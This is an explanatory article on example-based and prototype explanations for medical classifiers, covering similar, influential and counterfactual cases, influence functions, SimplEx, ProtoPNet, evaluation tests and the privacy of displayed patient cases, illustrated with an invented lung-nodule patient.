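# Example-Based and Prototype Explanations for Medical Classifiers

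## What an example-based explanation is

An example-based explanation uses cases to explain a model's prediction. The cases may be patients the model learned from, a typical patient with a given diagnosis, or a similar patient who got a different result. In medicine, the model is usually a classifier, a program that uses data about one patient to score each of a fixed set of categories, such as malignant and benign. The category with the highest score is the prediction. The data may be an image (represented as a grid of brightness values), a row of the medical record with age, blood results and past diagnoses, or both.

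A training algorithm finds the rule that turns the data into scores by adjusting a very large number of internal weights until the scores fit the known diagnoses of past patients. Each of those patients' records or images is a training case. Most recent classifiers for medical images are neural networks, which do their calculation in layers. A late layer reduces the patient's data to a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, called the patient's embedding. The network calculates its scores from the embedding. The distance between two embeddings measures how similar the patients are in the model's representation. Two patients with nearly the same embedding will generally get nearly the same scores, even if a radiologist would not consider their scans similar.

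Most explanations of medical classifiers score features rather than present examples. A heatmap over a scan marks the regions that changed the model's score most, and for a medical record a method may attach a number to each blood value. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (Patrício, Neves and Teixeira, 2022) lists examples as one of four types of explanation, alongside visual, textual and concept-based ones. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) distinguishes feature scores, which show which features matter, from examples, which show which past patients a case resembles. A heatmap shows that the model relied on a region but not what in that region it used, and a similar patient provides a whole comparable case without showing which shared feature produced the match.

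### One patient, four kinds of example

Maria, an invented patient, is 61, quit smoking ten years ago and has an 11 mm nodule in the upper lobe of her right lung. A classifier trained on several thousand CT scans, along with each patient's age and smoking history, gives her nodule a 0.71 probability of being malignant.

- As a similar case, Maria's doctor would receive the scan of a 66-year-old man from the training data whose embedding lies closer to hers than anyone else's, along with his biopsy result.
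- As an influential case, the doctor would receive a training case whose removal from the training data would noticeably change Maria's score, say from 0.71 to 0.64 after retraining. This might be a 40-year-old who never smoked and whose tumour looked odd.
- As a prototype, the doctor would receive a typical malignant case, or a typical part of one: perhaps a small patch of scan showing a nodule with a spiky edge, with a number for how closely Maria's nodule matches it.
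- As a counterfactual case, the doctor would receive someone who differs from Maria in few respects and gets the other prediction, e.g. a 60-year-old former smoker with a 7 mm nodule whom the model classes as benign. An edited version of Maria's own scan, with the nodule shrunk, would also count.

Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that use real training data as examples, give definitions that make the differences exact. Write $D$ for the training data, $e(x)$ for the embedding of patient $x$, and $h(x)$ for the category the model predicts. If embedding distance is the chosen measure, then

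$$\text{similar}(x) = \arg\min_{z \in D} \lVert e(x) - e(z) \rVert$$

$$\text{counterfactual}(x) = \arg\min_{z \in D,\; h(z) \neq h(x)} \lVert e(x) - e(z) \rVert$$

The two searches are the same except for one condition, that the counterfactual patient must get a different prediction. Influence has a different form altogether. If $f_D(x)$ is the score from a model trained on $D$, the influence of training case $z$ on patient $x$ is

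$$f_D(x) - f_{D \setminus z}(x)$$

i.e. the score with $z$ in the training data minus the score without it. No distance appears in it. And a prototype need not involve $x$ at all: a developer or a training algorithm picks it to represent a class, before Maria ever has a scan.

### Three questions that look like one

Patient cases displayed next to Maria's score can show which patients resemble her, how her prediction would change if her data changed, or which other patients her prediction depends on. A reader can easily assume that cases showing one of these things show all three.

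| Kind of example | Which patients resemble this one? | How would the prediction change with the input? | Which other patients does the prediction depend on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar case | Yes, under the stated distance | No | No |
| Influential case | Not reliably | No | Yes, through training |
| Prototype | Yes, by comparison with a typical case | No | Only if the model computes its score from prototypes |
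| Counterfactual case | Partly: it is the nearest patient with another prediction | Yes, at a single point | No |

Resemblance and dependence are probably the most tempting to confuse. Suppose the 66-year-old man is one of forty nearly identical patients in the training data. If he is removed and the model is retrained, it learns the same thing from the other thirty-nine, so Maria's closest match has almost no influence on her score. A case that doesn't resemble hers can also have a large influence. Poché and colleagues explain that the standard estimate of influence works somewhat like a search for nearest neighbours, but gives extra weight to training cases that the model fits badly and accounts for how much the rest of the data offset a case's removal. Outliers can therefore dominate, which is why Maria's influential case could be a 40-year-old with an unusual tumour.

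One patient's prediction can also depend on others because some models use other patients' data when making a prediction. For instance, a model may use a patient graph, a network that links patients whom its builder judged similar or related. Checking whether Maria's score depends on those links requires a different test from retraining.

Similar cases don't show how the prediction would change if the inputs changed. The 66-year-old man may be a perfect match, but his scan gives no hint of what the model would do with a 7 mm nodule. The counterfactual patient gives only a limited hint. She is a real person who differs from Maria in several ways at once (nodule size, a year of age, perhaps the scanner), so the changed prediction doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. The boundary between the two predictions may also be more complicated than a pair of cases suggests. Poché and colleagues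 cite work showing that a straight line between two contrasting cases can cross the boundary several times. The counterfactual case also provides information only about the model, not about Maria's actual risk of cancer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper is about language software, but its terms are now used well beyond that field. It gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation attached. The judge will assume that the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because nothing prompts the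 judge to doubt it.

An explanation that looks wrong but accurately describes the model is much more useful than the reverse. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations in medical imaging, describes a classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image to tell sick patients from healthy ones. An explanation that highlights the background looks wrong next to an outline of the tumour, but it correctly shows what the model is using and so exposes the fault.

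*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) treats faithfulness and plausibility as clinical requirements, because users need faithfulness to form an accurate picture of when the model works and plausibility to catch its mistakes by judging the explanation. But a radiologist can learn about the model by judging an explanation only if the explanation is faithful. A radiologist who finds an unfaithful explanation nonsensical learns nothing about the model, and one who finds it sensible is falsely reassured.

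Examples need particular care here because a real patient looks convincing whatever the reason for choosing them. In their survey, Poché and colleagues call real training cases plausible by definition, meaning that the data are realistic, unlike artificial images that may not look like any possible patient. A malignant nodule picked at random from the archive and placed next to Maria's would be just as plausible in this sense. How much a similar case reveals about the model depends on the distance measure used to choose it. The survey reports that distances between raw inputs, such as pixel values, mostly describe the data, so recent methods use the model too, for example by measuring distance between embeddings.

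Even when two cases match under the right distance, a reader can misunderstand why. If two objects are both red and round, a person may assume that colour made them similar when the model used shape. Maria's radiologist might see two spiky nodules and conclude that the model recognises spikiness, when the embeddings are close because both scans came from the same machine. The retrieved case would be faithful in the sense that the model does place the two patients together, but the radiologist would be wrong about the reason.

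There is no direct measure of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies, each with its own assumptions. It calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem because the tests' conclusions can vary with the task and the model. The same caution seems right for medical classifiers, where a faithfulness result is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

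### Added afterwards or built in, one case or many

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model. Other models have built-in explanations, produced by the same calculation as the prediction. In *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) worry that post hoc explanations may not match what the model does and may be too limited to account for its behaviour, and they present built-in explanations as more faithful. Preferring them is a reasonable default, though a model can compare Maria's nodule with a stored patch and still respond to something in the patch that no radiologist would notice.

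Prototypes can be post hoc, built into the model, or neither. A developer can pick typical patients from the data without using the model, which according to Poché and colleagues is the most common approach. These prototypes summarise the dataset but don't explain the classifier. A developer can also pick prototypes post hoc, using the model's embeddings or outputs. Or the model can learn its prototypes during training and compute every score by comparing the input with them, as in ProtoPNet, a neural network that matches patches of a new image with stored patches from training images. Readers need to know which kind of prototype they have been given before they can interpret a "prototype explanation".

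Explanations also differ in how many patients they cover. A case-level explanation concerns one prediction, such as Maria's score of 0.71. A group-level explanation describes how the model treats a whole set of patients, such as scoring former smokers higher than people who never smoked when their nodules look the same. The most common terms in the technical literature are "local" and "global", where global usually means the model's behaviour in general. Similar and counterfactual cases are case-level. Influential cases can work at both levels, since a developer can look for the training cases that affected Maria's score or those that most affected the model overall. Prototypes can also work at both levels, since the full set summarises a class and the one patch that Maria's nodule matched applies only to her case.

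### How common each kind is

Example-based explanations are rare in research on radiological images of cancer. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explanation methods to such images. Of the 305 studies whose explanations were purely post hoc, 163 relied on visualisation, 111 on feature relevance and 6 (2%) on examples. A separate category of 7 studies includes models with built-in prototypes, along with concept-based and causal designs. The review left out microscope images of tissue and close-up images of skin, so its counts don't represent all of medical imaging.

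Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found a larger share of example-based explanations among 51 imaging studies in which health professionals judged the explanations. Feature attribution was used in 37 studies and examples in 11, with some studies using both. This may mean that researchers who work with examples are more inclined to show them to clinicians, but the two reviews cover different fields and periods, so the comparison is rough. By individual method, counterfactuals appear 5 times, influence functions (the usual way to estimate influence without retraining) twice and ProtoPNet twice, while Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, appears 20 times. The counterfactuals in that count are modified inputs, and plain retrieval of similar cases is not listed separately.

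### Why cases might suit clinicians

The usual argument for examples is that doctors already think in terms of cases. Bektaş and Gönen assert that prototypes resonate with clinicians, and *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology*, a study of chest X-ray retrieval, states that radiologists usually look for similar cases when a diagnosis is difficult, but neither paper tests its claim.

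Psychology offers some support. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues, 2023) describes fast diagnosis as pattern recognition, in which a physician matches the patient either to one earlier patient or to an abstract pattern formed from many. These two kinds of match correspond fairly closely to similar cases and prototypes. In *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, Schmidt and Mamede (2020) also think that memory holds both individual cases and abstract patterns, and they cite an experiment in which diagnoses of skin conditions were more accurate when a similar case had come just before.

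The same research shows that past cases can mislead doctors, even though they are natural to reason with. In an experiment that both reviews cite, family medicine residents practised on electrocardiograms with short patient descriptions and then diagnosed new ones. When an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's job, matched an earlier case, the residents were more likely to wrongly repeat the earlier diagnosis. Caddick and colleagues also describe physicians who had a patient bleed severely while on the blood thinner warfarin. For at least a year afterwards, these physicians were about 20% less likely to prescribe it to patients with atrial fibrillation, for whom it is standard treatment.

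None of these experiments showed doctors the cases a model had chosen, so it is still a hypothesis that examples help clinicians use a classifier well. The direct tests so far are weak. Ud Din and colleagues rate only 8 of their 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and the largest study, in which counterfactual images did better than two feature-scoring methods, recruited non-experts.

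## Finding the training cases that resemble or shaped a prediction

A developer needs only a distance measure and an archive to search to find the patients whom the model places close to Maria. Finding the patients who shaped her score is much harder, because the developer has to estimate what the model would have been without them.

### Choosing what counts as similar

To set up a similarity search, the developer first chooses a space, i.e. the list of numbers that represents each patient. The list can contain raw features such as age and nodule size, the same features weighted so that some count more, or the model's embedding. The developer then chooses how to compare the lists. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, so one large difference dominates less. Cosine similarity treats the lists as vectors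 and compares their directions, ignoring their magnitudes.

Raw features need rescaling first, since otherwise a gap of ten years would outweigh a gap of 4 mm just because of the units. In the invented example below, the raw distance is Euclidean, with age and years since quitting divided by 40 and nodule size divided by 20. The weighted distance also multiplies nodule size by 5. The embedding has only two numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

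| Patient | Age | Years since quitting | Nodule (mm) | Raw distance | Weighted distance | Embedding | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 61 | 10 | 11 | | | (0.8, 0.3) | |
| A | 62 | 11 | 15 | 0.20 | 1.00 | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.63 |
| B | 71 | 14 | 11 | 0.27 | 0.27 | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.50 |
| C | 66 | 30 | 13 | 0.53 | 0.72 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.10 |

Patient A is closest to Maria by raw distance, B by weighted distance, and C by distance in the embedding. C is the 66-year-old man whose scan Maria's doctor received. His smoking history is quite unlike hers, but the embedding also depends on the scans, and something in them placed the two patients close together.

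Which patient to show depends on what the doctor wants to know. A and B help answer a clinical question about people of Maria's age or with a nodule the size of hers. Only C provides information about the classifier, and he may not be a good clinical match. Santiago, Correia and colleagues warn in *Global and Local Explanations for Skin Cancer Diagnosis Using Prototypes* that closeness in an embedding does not guarantee that two skin lesions are similar.

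### A risk tool that predicts from ten patients

Some models make predictions by searching for similar patients. Fang, Tan and colleagues built one from the records of 10,059 patients at a public clinic in Singapore (*Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction*, 2021). All of the patients had type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure or abnormal blood lipids, and none had yet developed complications. The model estimates the risk of an eye, foot, kidney or cardiovascular complication within five years.

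It describes each patient with 69 variables, including age, years with each condition, blood results and the daily doses of 42 drugs. Three clinicians agreed on weights from 1 to 10. Years with each condition got 10, age and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) got 5, and each drug dose got 1. With every variable rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance between patients $A$ and $B$ is

$$\text{dist}(A,B)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{69}\left(w_i a_i - w_i b_i\right)^2}$$

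The weights are squared, so a variable with weight 10 counts a hundred times as much in the sum as one with weight 1. The clinicians may not have intended that ratio.

The tool then finds the ten nearest patients and counts how many developed a complication. If four did, the estimated risk is 40%. These ten patients are a faithful explanation because the tool calculates the estimate only from their outcomes.

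This transparency comes with some loss of accuracy. Fang and colleagues compared models by AUROC, the probability that a patient who develops a complication gets a higher score than one who doesn't (0.5 is chance). On 3,018 test patients, the tool reached 0.718, and 0.688 without the clinicians' weights. Logistic regression reached 0.695, while a random forest and a support vector machine, two standard methods that are harder to inspect, reached 0.764 and 0.766.

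Ten patients are also very few for estimating a percentage. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion $\hat p$ observed in $n$ people, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

For four out of ten, the interval runs from about 17% to 69%. About 26% of all the patients in the study developed a complication, so four out of ten isn't enough to show that a patient's risk is above the clinic's average. The interval also assumes that the ten are a random sample of people with the same risk as the patient. The nearest patients can be systematically healthier or sicker than the patient, which adds error that the formula leaves out.

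Fang and colleagues suggest that tools like this may need less scrutiny before deployment because they report what happened to similar patients rather than predict what will happen to this one. This seems wrong, because a doctor who cites the 40% figure to persuade someone to start insulin is using it as a forecast.

Taking more neighbours narrows the interval. Forty out of a hundred, for example, would give about 31% to 50%. But the hundredth-nearest patient is less similar than the tenth, so the best number depends on how many similar patients the archive contains, and a fixed number will suit some patients badly. For an unusual patient, the search returns ten people even if none of them is close. Fang and colleagues say the model should flag such patients as outside its scope, which a developer could do by setting a maximum distance.

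Missing data can also create false matches, because two patients can match on values that were never measured. HbA1c was missing for 77% of the patients, largely because people without diabetes don't need the test, and the tool filled the gaps with a normal value. Body mass index was missing for 14%, and the tool filled those gaps with the average.

### Neighbours found after the prediction

Most neural networks make predictions without retrieving training cases, so a search for similar patients is post hoc. The cases it finds are evidence about how the model represents patients.

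*Explainable deep learning for disease activity prediction in chronic inflammatory joint diseases* (Trottet, Allam and colleagues, 2024) describes DAS-Net, a network trained on 10,589 Swiss patients with inflammatory arthritis. It predicts a patient's disease activity score at a future visit, either DAS28, used mostly for rheumatoid arthritis, or ASDAS, used mostly for arthritis of the spine. The network condenses the patient's visits, drugs, questionnaires and demographics into an embedding and calculates the score from that. A separate search then finds the 50 training embeddings closest to the patient's by L1 distance. Each patient has a different embedding at each point in time, so several of the 50 matches may come from the same person.

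Trottet and colleagues tested the matches by using the average future score of the 50 neighbours as a prediction. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Source of the prediction | ASDAS | DAS28 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS-Net itself | 0.510 | 0.965 |
| Nearest patients by embedding | 0.506 | 0.966 |
| Nearest patients by raw data | 0.681 | 1.218 |
| Random patients | 0.915 | 1.863 |

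Predictions from the neighbours are as accurate as the network's, which is good evidence that the embedding groups patients by whatever predicts their disease activity. It is weaker evidence about any single prediction, because two methods can be equally accurate on average and still disagree about a particular patient. A more direct check would compare the network's scores for the 50 neighbours with its score for the patient they are supposed to explain.

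Individual examples can also mislead. Trottet and colleagues show a woman with rheumatoid arthritis and a DAS28 of 4.4, well above the average of 3.1. Her neighbours average 4.2 and are all women who smoke, so her sex and smoking appear to have been decisive. But across the whole test set, smokers made up 27% of smokers' neighbours, compared with 23% overall. Smoking might matter more for her than for most people, or it might just be correlated with something else the network uses.

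### Rebuilding a patient from chosen cases

A list of neighbours doesn't show how much each one contributes to the match, or whether together they account for the patient at all. SimplEx, a method from Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, addresses both problems by rebuilding the patient's embedding as a weighted mix of other patients' embeddings. The user first chooses a set of reference patients, called the corpus. If their embeddings are $h_1,\dots,h_C$ and the new patient's is $h$, SimplEx finds the mix

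$$\hat h=\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c h_c,\qquad w_c\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c=1$$

that comes closest to $h$. In many networks the last step from embedding to scores is linear (it only multiplies and adds), so the same weights that rebuild the embedding also rebuild the scores. SimplEx needs this property and doesn't work without it. It applies to the scores before the network converts them to probabilities.

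In the worked example, a model predicts that a man called Joe will die of his prostate cancer. SimplEx represents him as a mix of 66% Bill, who died of prostate cancer, and 34% Max, who survived. The 66% is Bill's share of the mix, not Joe's risk of death. SimplEx also starts from an average patient and scores each of Bill's and Max's features by how far it moves the embedding towards Joe's.

The model in this example was trained on data from a US cancer registry. With a corpus of 100 patients, a mix of about five reproduced the model's embeddings and scores almost exactly. Averages of nearest neighbours were less accurate and got worse as they included irrelevant patients, whereas SimplEx can give those patients a weight of zero.

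A large residual, which is the distance between $h$ and $\hat h$, is a warning sign. In the table with Maria, no mix of A, B and C comes closer to her than C alone, so her residual is 0.10. That number is hard to interpret without the residuals of ordinary patients for comparison. Crabbé and colleagues compared the residuals of 100 American and 100 British patients, using an American corpus. The British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of disease, tended to have larger residuals. Sorting by residual identified them better than the nearest-neighbour methods did, though not perfectly, since some Americans resembled them.

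SimplEx's weights aren't always unique, because more than one mix may fit equally well. The corpus doesn't have to come from the training data, so a large weight doesn't show whether the model learned from that patient. Some tumour grades in the cancer data followed inconsistent rules, so Crabbé and colleagues describe their models as illustrative and unfit for medical use.

### What to show with each case

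A retrieved case should come with the patient's data, the true outcome, the model's prediction for that patient and the case's distance from the new patient. In *Can surgeons trust AI?*, Brandenburg, Müller-Stich and colleagues (2025) propose showing surgeons whether the model was right about each similar patient, but they don't test this.

An example from Crabbé and colleagues shows how the choice of corpus could help a doctor notice an error. The model misclassified a British patient, whom SimplEx then rebuilt as a mix of patients from an American corpus and, separately, from a British one. All the American patients in the mix had similar features and correct predictions, so the result looked sound. In the British mix, the model had misclassified the patient with the largest weight, which would have given a British doctor reason for doubt. The paper doesn't report how often this kind of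 warning is correct. Correct predictions on training cases are also weak reassurance, because a model usually fits the patients it learned from better than new ones.

The skin lesion system from Santiago and colleagues classifies images by comparing them with prototypes, then retrieves similar images from the predicted diagnosis only. In one of their examples, it mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole. Because the search is restricted to moles, it can't retrieve the melanomas that might have alerted a dermatologist to the error.

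The Singapore tool marks patients who did well in green, those with some complications or worsening test results in orange, and those with several complications in red. The doctor can also open one patient's history. In a mock consultation, four of the ten patients shown for a 40-year-old man with poorly controlled diabetes were orange or red. The doctor then picked out a 59-year-old who had started insulin, brought his blood sugar under control and avoided complications. The doctor chose this persuasive story because of how it ended, and one good outcome can't show that insulin caused it. Showing all ten histories, or at least those of the patients who started insulin, would be fairer.

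### Which training cases shaped the prediction

Leave-one-out retraining directly measures a training case's influence on Maria's score by removing the case, retraining the model, and comparing the new score with the original. Testing each of several thousand training cases takes several thousand training runs. Neural networks also vary a little from run to run, so a small change in the score may be noise.

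Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise the average loss, where the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model fits case $z$. Their method calculates how the best weights would shift if $z$ counted very slightly more, then extrapolates to the point where it counts for nothing. For $n$ training cases, the estimated change in the loss on patient $x$ after removing $z$ is

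$$L(x,\theta_{-z})-L(x,\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(x,\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the pull of case $z$ on each weight, which is strong when the model fits $z$ badly. $H$, a table of second derivatives of the average loss, describes how firmly the training data hold the weights in place, and its inverse converts the pull into a change in the weights. $\nabla L(x,\theta)$ measures how much that change affects the loss on $x$. Maria has no confirmed diagnosis, so her loss has to use the predicted one.

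A positive result means the model would be less sure of its prediction without $z$. However, Koh and Liang define influence so that a supporting case gets a negative value, while *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives it a positive one. A display should therefore show what positive and negative values mean.

A very simple model illustrates the size of the influence method's approximation error. Suppose the model gives everyone the average outcome of its ten training cases, four of which had complications, so it predicts 0.40. Without one of those four, it would predict 3/9, or 0.333, while the influence method estimates 0.340. With thousands of cases, the error almost disappears.

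Neural networks are harder because $H$ is far too large to invert. Koh and Liang avoid inverting it by using an iterative method or by estimating the result from random samples of the training data. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of retraining. For a neural network that hadn't finished training, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.86. That network had only 2,616 weights, so this is limited evidence that the estimates would be accurate for a modern medical classifier.

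The estimates also become less reliable when many cases are removed at once. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a group can change the weights substantially, while the standard formula assumes a small change. They add a second-order term, which gave more accurate estimates of the effect of removing a group in linear models. This matters, for example, when estimating how much one hospital's patients shaped the model.

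Influence can reveal faults that are hard to see in other ways. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict hospital readmission on about 20,000 diabetic patients, after removing 20 of the 24 children under ten. Three of the four children who remained had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. Its weight for being a child didn't stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But when they ranked the training cases by their influence on the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next cases.

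These four were at least the same kind of patient as the child in question, but influential cases often are not. In another experiment, Koh and Liang looked for the training images that most helped a network recognise a particular fish. Some were photographs of dogs, which the network represented very differently from the fish, probably because dogs help fix the boundary between the two classes. In the same way, a benign nodule in the training set could strengthen Maria's malignant prediction, though a doctor who saw it labelled "relevant case" would probably take it as evidence against malignancy.

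#### Sharing credit between near-identical cases

Leave-one-out influence misses cases that can stand in for each other, such as Maria's forty nearly identical patients. Data Shapley values handle this by averaging a case's contribution over every possible training set. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Shapley Computation*, give the formula

$$\phi(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{z\}}\frac{v(S\cup\{z\})-v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

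where $v(S)$ is some measure of how well a model trained on the subset $S$ does, such as its confidence in Maria's prediction. Suppose there are only two training cases, and either one is enough to get the prediction right. Removing one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out influence of zero. The Shapley formula averages a contribution of 1 (when the case is alone) and 0 (when the other is already there), which gives each case ½.

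Exact calculation is infeasible for real datasets because even 20 training cases have over a million subsets, each needing a trained model. Practical methods therefore approximate. Yang and colleagues assume that each prediction depends on a small part of the training data, which in a nearest-neighbour model is the nearest patients. They estimate the values for a new patient in milliseconds from those of patients whom the model handles similarly, and they reduce the computation needed to add a training case by a factor of up to a thousand. The assumption fits the Singapore tool well, but it would have to be checked for a deep network that learned from all the patients at once.

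### Testing the retrieved cases

A developer can easily check whether a retrieval method depends on what the model has learned. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) replace the trained model with one whose weights are random. They rank all the training cases by similarity to a patient under each model and measure the correlation between the two rankings. If the correlation is close to 1, the method would have picked nearly the same cases for a model that had learned nothing, so those cases can't explain the trained model's prediction.

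Two further tests assess whether the cases make sense to a user. The same-class test checks that the top match belongs to the predicted class. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes that random picks pass this test half the time when there are two equally common classes. For the same-subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues merged the original classes at random into two groups, trained a model on the groups and checked whether the top match came from the same original class. A medical equivalent would be to train a model only on the labels "malignant" and "benign", then check whether the top match for each cancer is the same type of cancer.

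The table shows average pass rates for five of their fourteen methods on image, text and tabular datasets.

| Method | Depends on the model? | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw features | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last-layer embedding | Yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine similarity, last-layer embedding | Yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Influence function | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
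| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The last method, which Hanawa and colleagues recommend, compares how two cases would each change the model's weights in training. Its near-perfect score on the same-class test is partly due to its design, because these changes depend on each case's label and tend to be similar for cases with the same label. Embedding distances work well for matching classes but no better than raw features for matching subclasses, so a malignant match for Maria could easily be a different kind of cancer.

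Influence functions did badly because they kept selecting the same few extreme training cases whatever the input. This makes them a poor way to find similar patients, though they may still measure influence correctly.

These are minimum requirements, and none of the datasets was medical. In the clinic, if Maria is close to the boundary between malignant and benign, a mixed set of neighbours is accurate and useful, but a method tuned to pass the same-class test would hide it. The random-weights test doesn't have this problem and makes a sensible first check for any medical retrieval system, followed by a comparison with randomly chosen patients, as was done for DAS-Net.

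### The privacy cost of showing real patients

Unlike a heatmap, a similar-case explanation shows one patient's record to explain another's prediction, and removing the name may not be enough to protect that patient's privacy. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* found that a neural network can match chest X-rays of the same person. An attacker who already has one X-ray of a known person, perhaps from a stolen disc, could find that person in a public dataset and read the attached information. Tabular records carry a risk too. The Singapore tool removes names, but an acquaintance might still recognise someone from an age, a set of drug doses and a five-year history from a single clinic.

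*Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires an altered image that replaces a real one to be intelligible, protect privacy and keep the medical evidence that made the case worth showing. Blurring loses that evidence. Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, try to meet all three requirements with a network that splits an image into identity features, medical features and everything else. They train it so that swapping one part leaves the others unchanged. To anonymise an image, they replace its identity features with artificial ones and rebuild it. The artificial features have to differ from those of every patient in the data, since borrowing or averaging real identities would protect the original patient but compromise other patients' privacy.

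In federated learning, several hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. The training case that best matches Maria's may then be at a hospital that can't share it. *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) proposes showing artificially generated cases instead, and presents this as a proof of concept.

It is difficult to establish whether such images are anonymous. *Concerns about using a digital mask to safeguard patient privacy* examined a published method for disguising patients' faces and found that identifiable features survived. It argues that making a face unrecognisable to people isn't enough to make an image anonymous, because European law also considers the technical means an attacker is reasonably likely to use. *Ensuring data protection for eye images by combining fine-tuned image synthesis* offers a score for the risk of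 re-identification, but the score depends on the embedding used to compute it and needs calibrating for each dataset.

Anonymisation also weakens the explanation, because the altered image is no longer the training case that the search found, and the model may embed it differently. A developer who shows an altered image should run it through the classifier again to confirm that its embedding is still close to the new patient's and its prediction hasn't changed. This check isn't enough for an influential case, because the model learned from the original record, not the altered image.

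## Building a classifier that compares patients with prototypes

Like the Singapore tool, a prototype classifier scores each new patient by comparing them with stored cases. The Singapore tool searches thousands of records every time, but a prototype classifier uses a much smaller set of typical cases, or typical parts of cases, that it learns during training.

Much of the later work on images builds on ProtoPNet, which *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced for telling bird species apart.

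### From an image to a probability

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary convolutional network, which tests every part of an image for the same small patterns. The network outputs a grid of embeddings, one for each region of the image. In the bird experiments, the grid was seven by seven, so each image had 49 embeddings.

A prototype is a list of numbers as long as one of these embeddings, and it belongs to one class. The network measures the squared Euclidean distance $d^2$ between the prototype and each of the 49 regions, then converts each distance into a similarity:

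$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

Here log is the natural logarithm, and $\varepsilon$ is a very small number that prevents division by zero when the match is perfect. The similarity is about 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01 and about 0.11 at a squared distance of 9. The network keeps the largest of the 49 similarities, so a prototype counts as present if any part of the image matches it well.

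Each class then gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the similarities to all the prototypes. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of +1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, it gives

$$P(\text{malignant})=\frac{e^{\text{malignant score}}}{e^{\text{malignant score}}+e^{\text{benign score}}}$$

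### Scoring Maria's nodule

Suppose a ProtoPNet has just two prototypes, a malignant one showing a spiky edge and a benign one showing a smooth edge. The best-matching regions of Maria's scan lie at a squared distance of 0.25 from the malignant prototype and 1 from the benign one. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the calculation is:

- Similarity to the malignant prototype: log(1.25 / 0.25) = 1.61
- Similarity to the benign prototype: log(2 / 1) = 0.69
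- Malignant score: 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.69 = 1.26
- Benign score: 0.69 − 0.5 × 1.61 = −0.11
- Malignant probability: about 0.80

Suppose someone edits the scan to smooth the nodule's edge, which raises the first distance to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Both similarities are then 0.69, and the malignant probability falls to 0.50. The two distances account for the whole change because the network computes the probability from them alone.

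A probability of 0.50 can also mean that the nodule matches neither prototype. If both squared distances were 9, both similarities would be 0.11 and the probability would again be 0.50. A radiologist therefore needs to see the similarities as well as the probability.

### How the network learns its prototypes

Training has three stages, which the developer can repeat. In the first, the training algorithm adjusts the network and the prototypes together to minimise

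$$\text{CrossEntropy}+\lambda_1\,\text{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. Clst is the average squared distance between a training image's best-matching region and the nearest prototype of the image's own class. Sep is the same average for the nearest prototype of any other class, with a minus sign in front. The two $\lambda$s control how much each term counts. Minimising the sum pulls every malignant nodule towards at least one malignant prototype and pushes it away from the benign ones.

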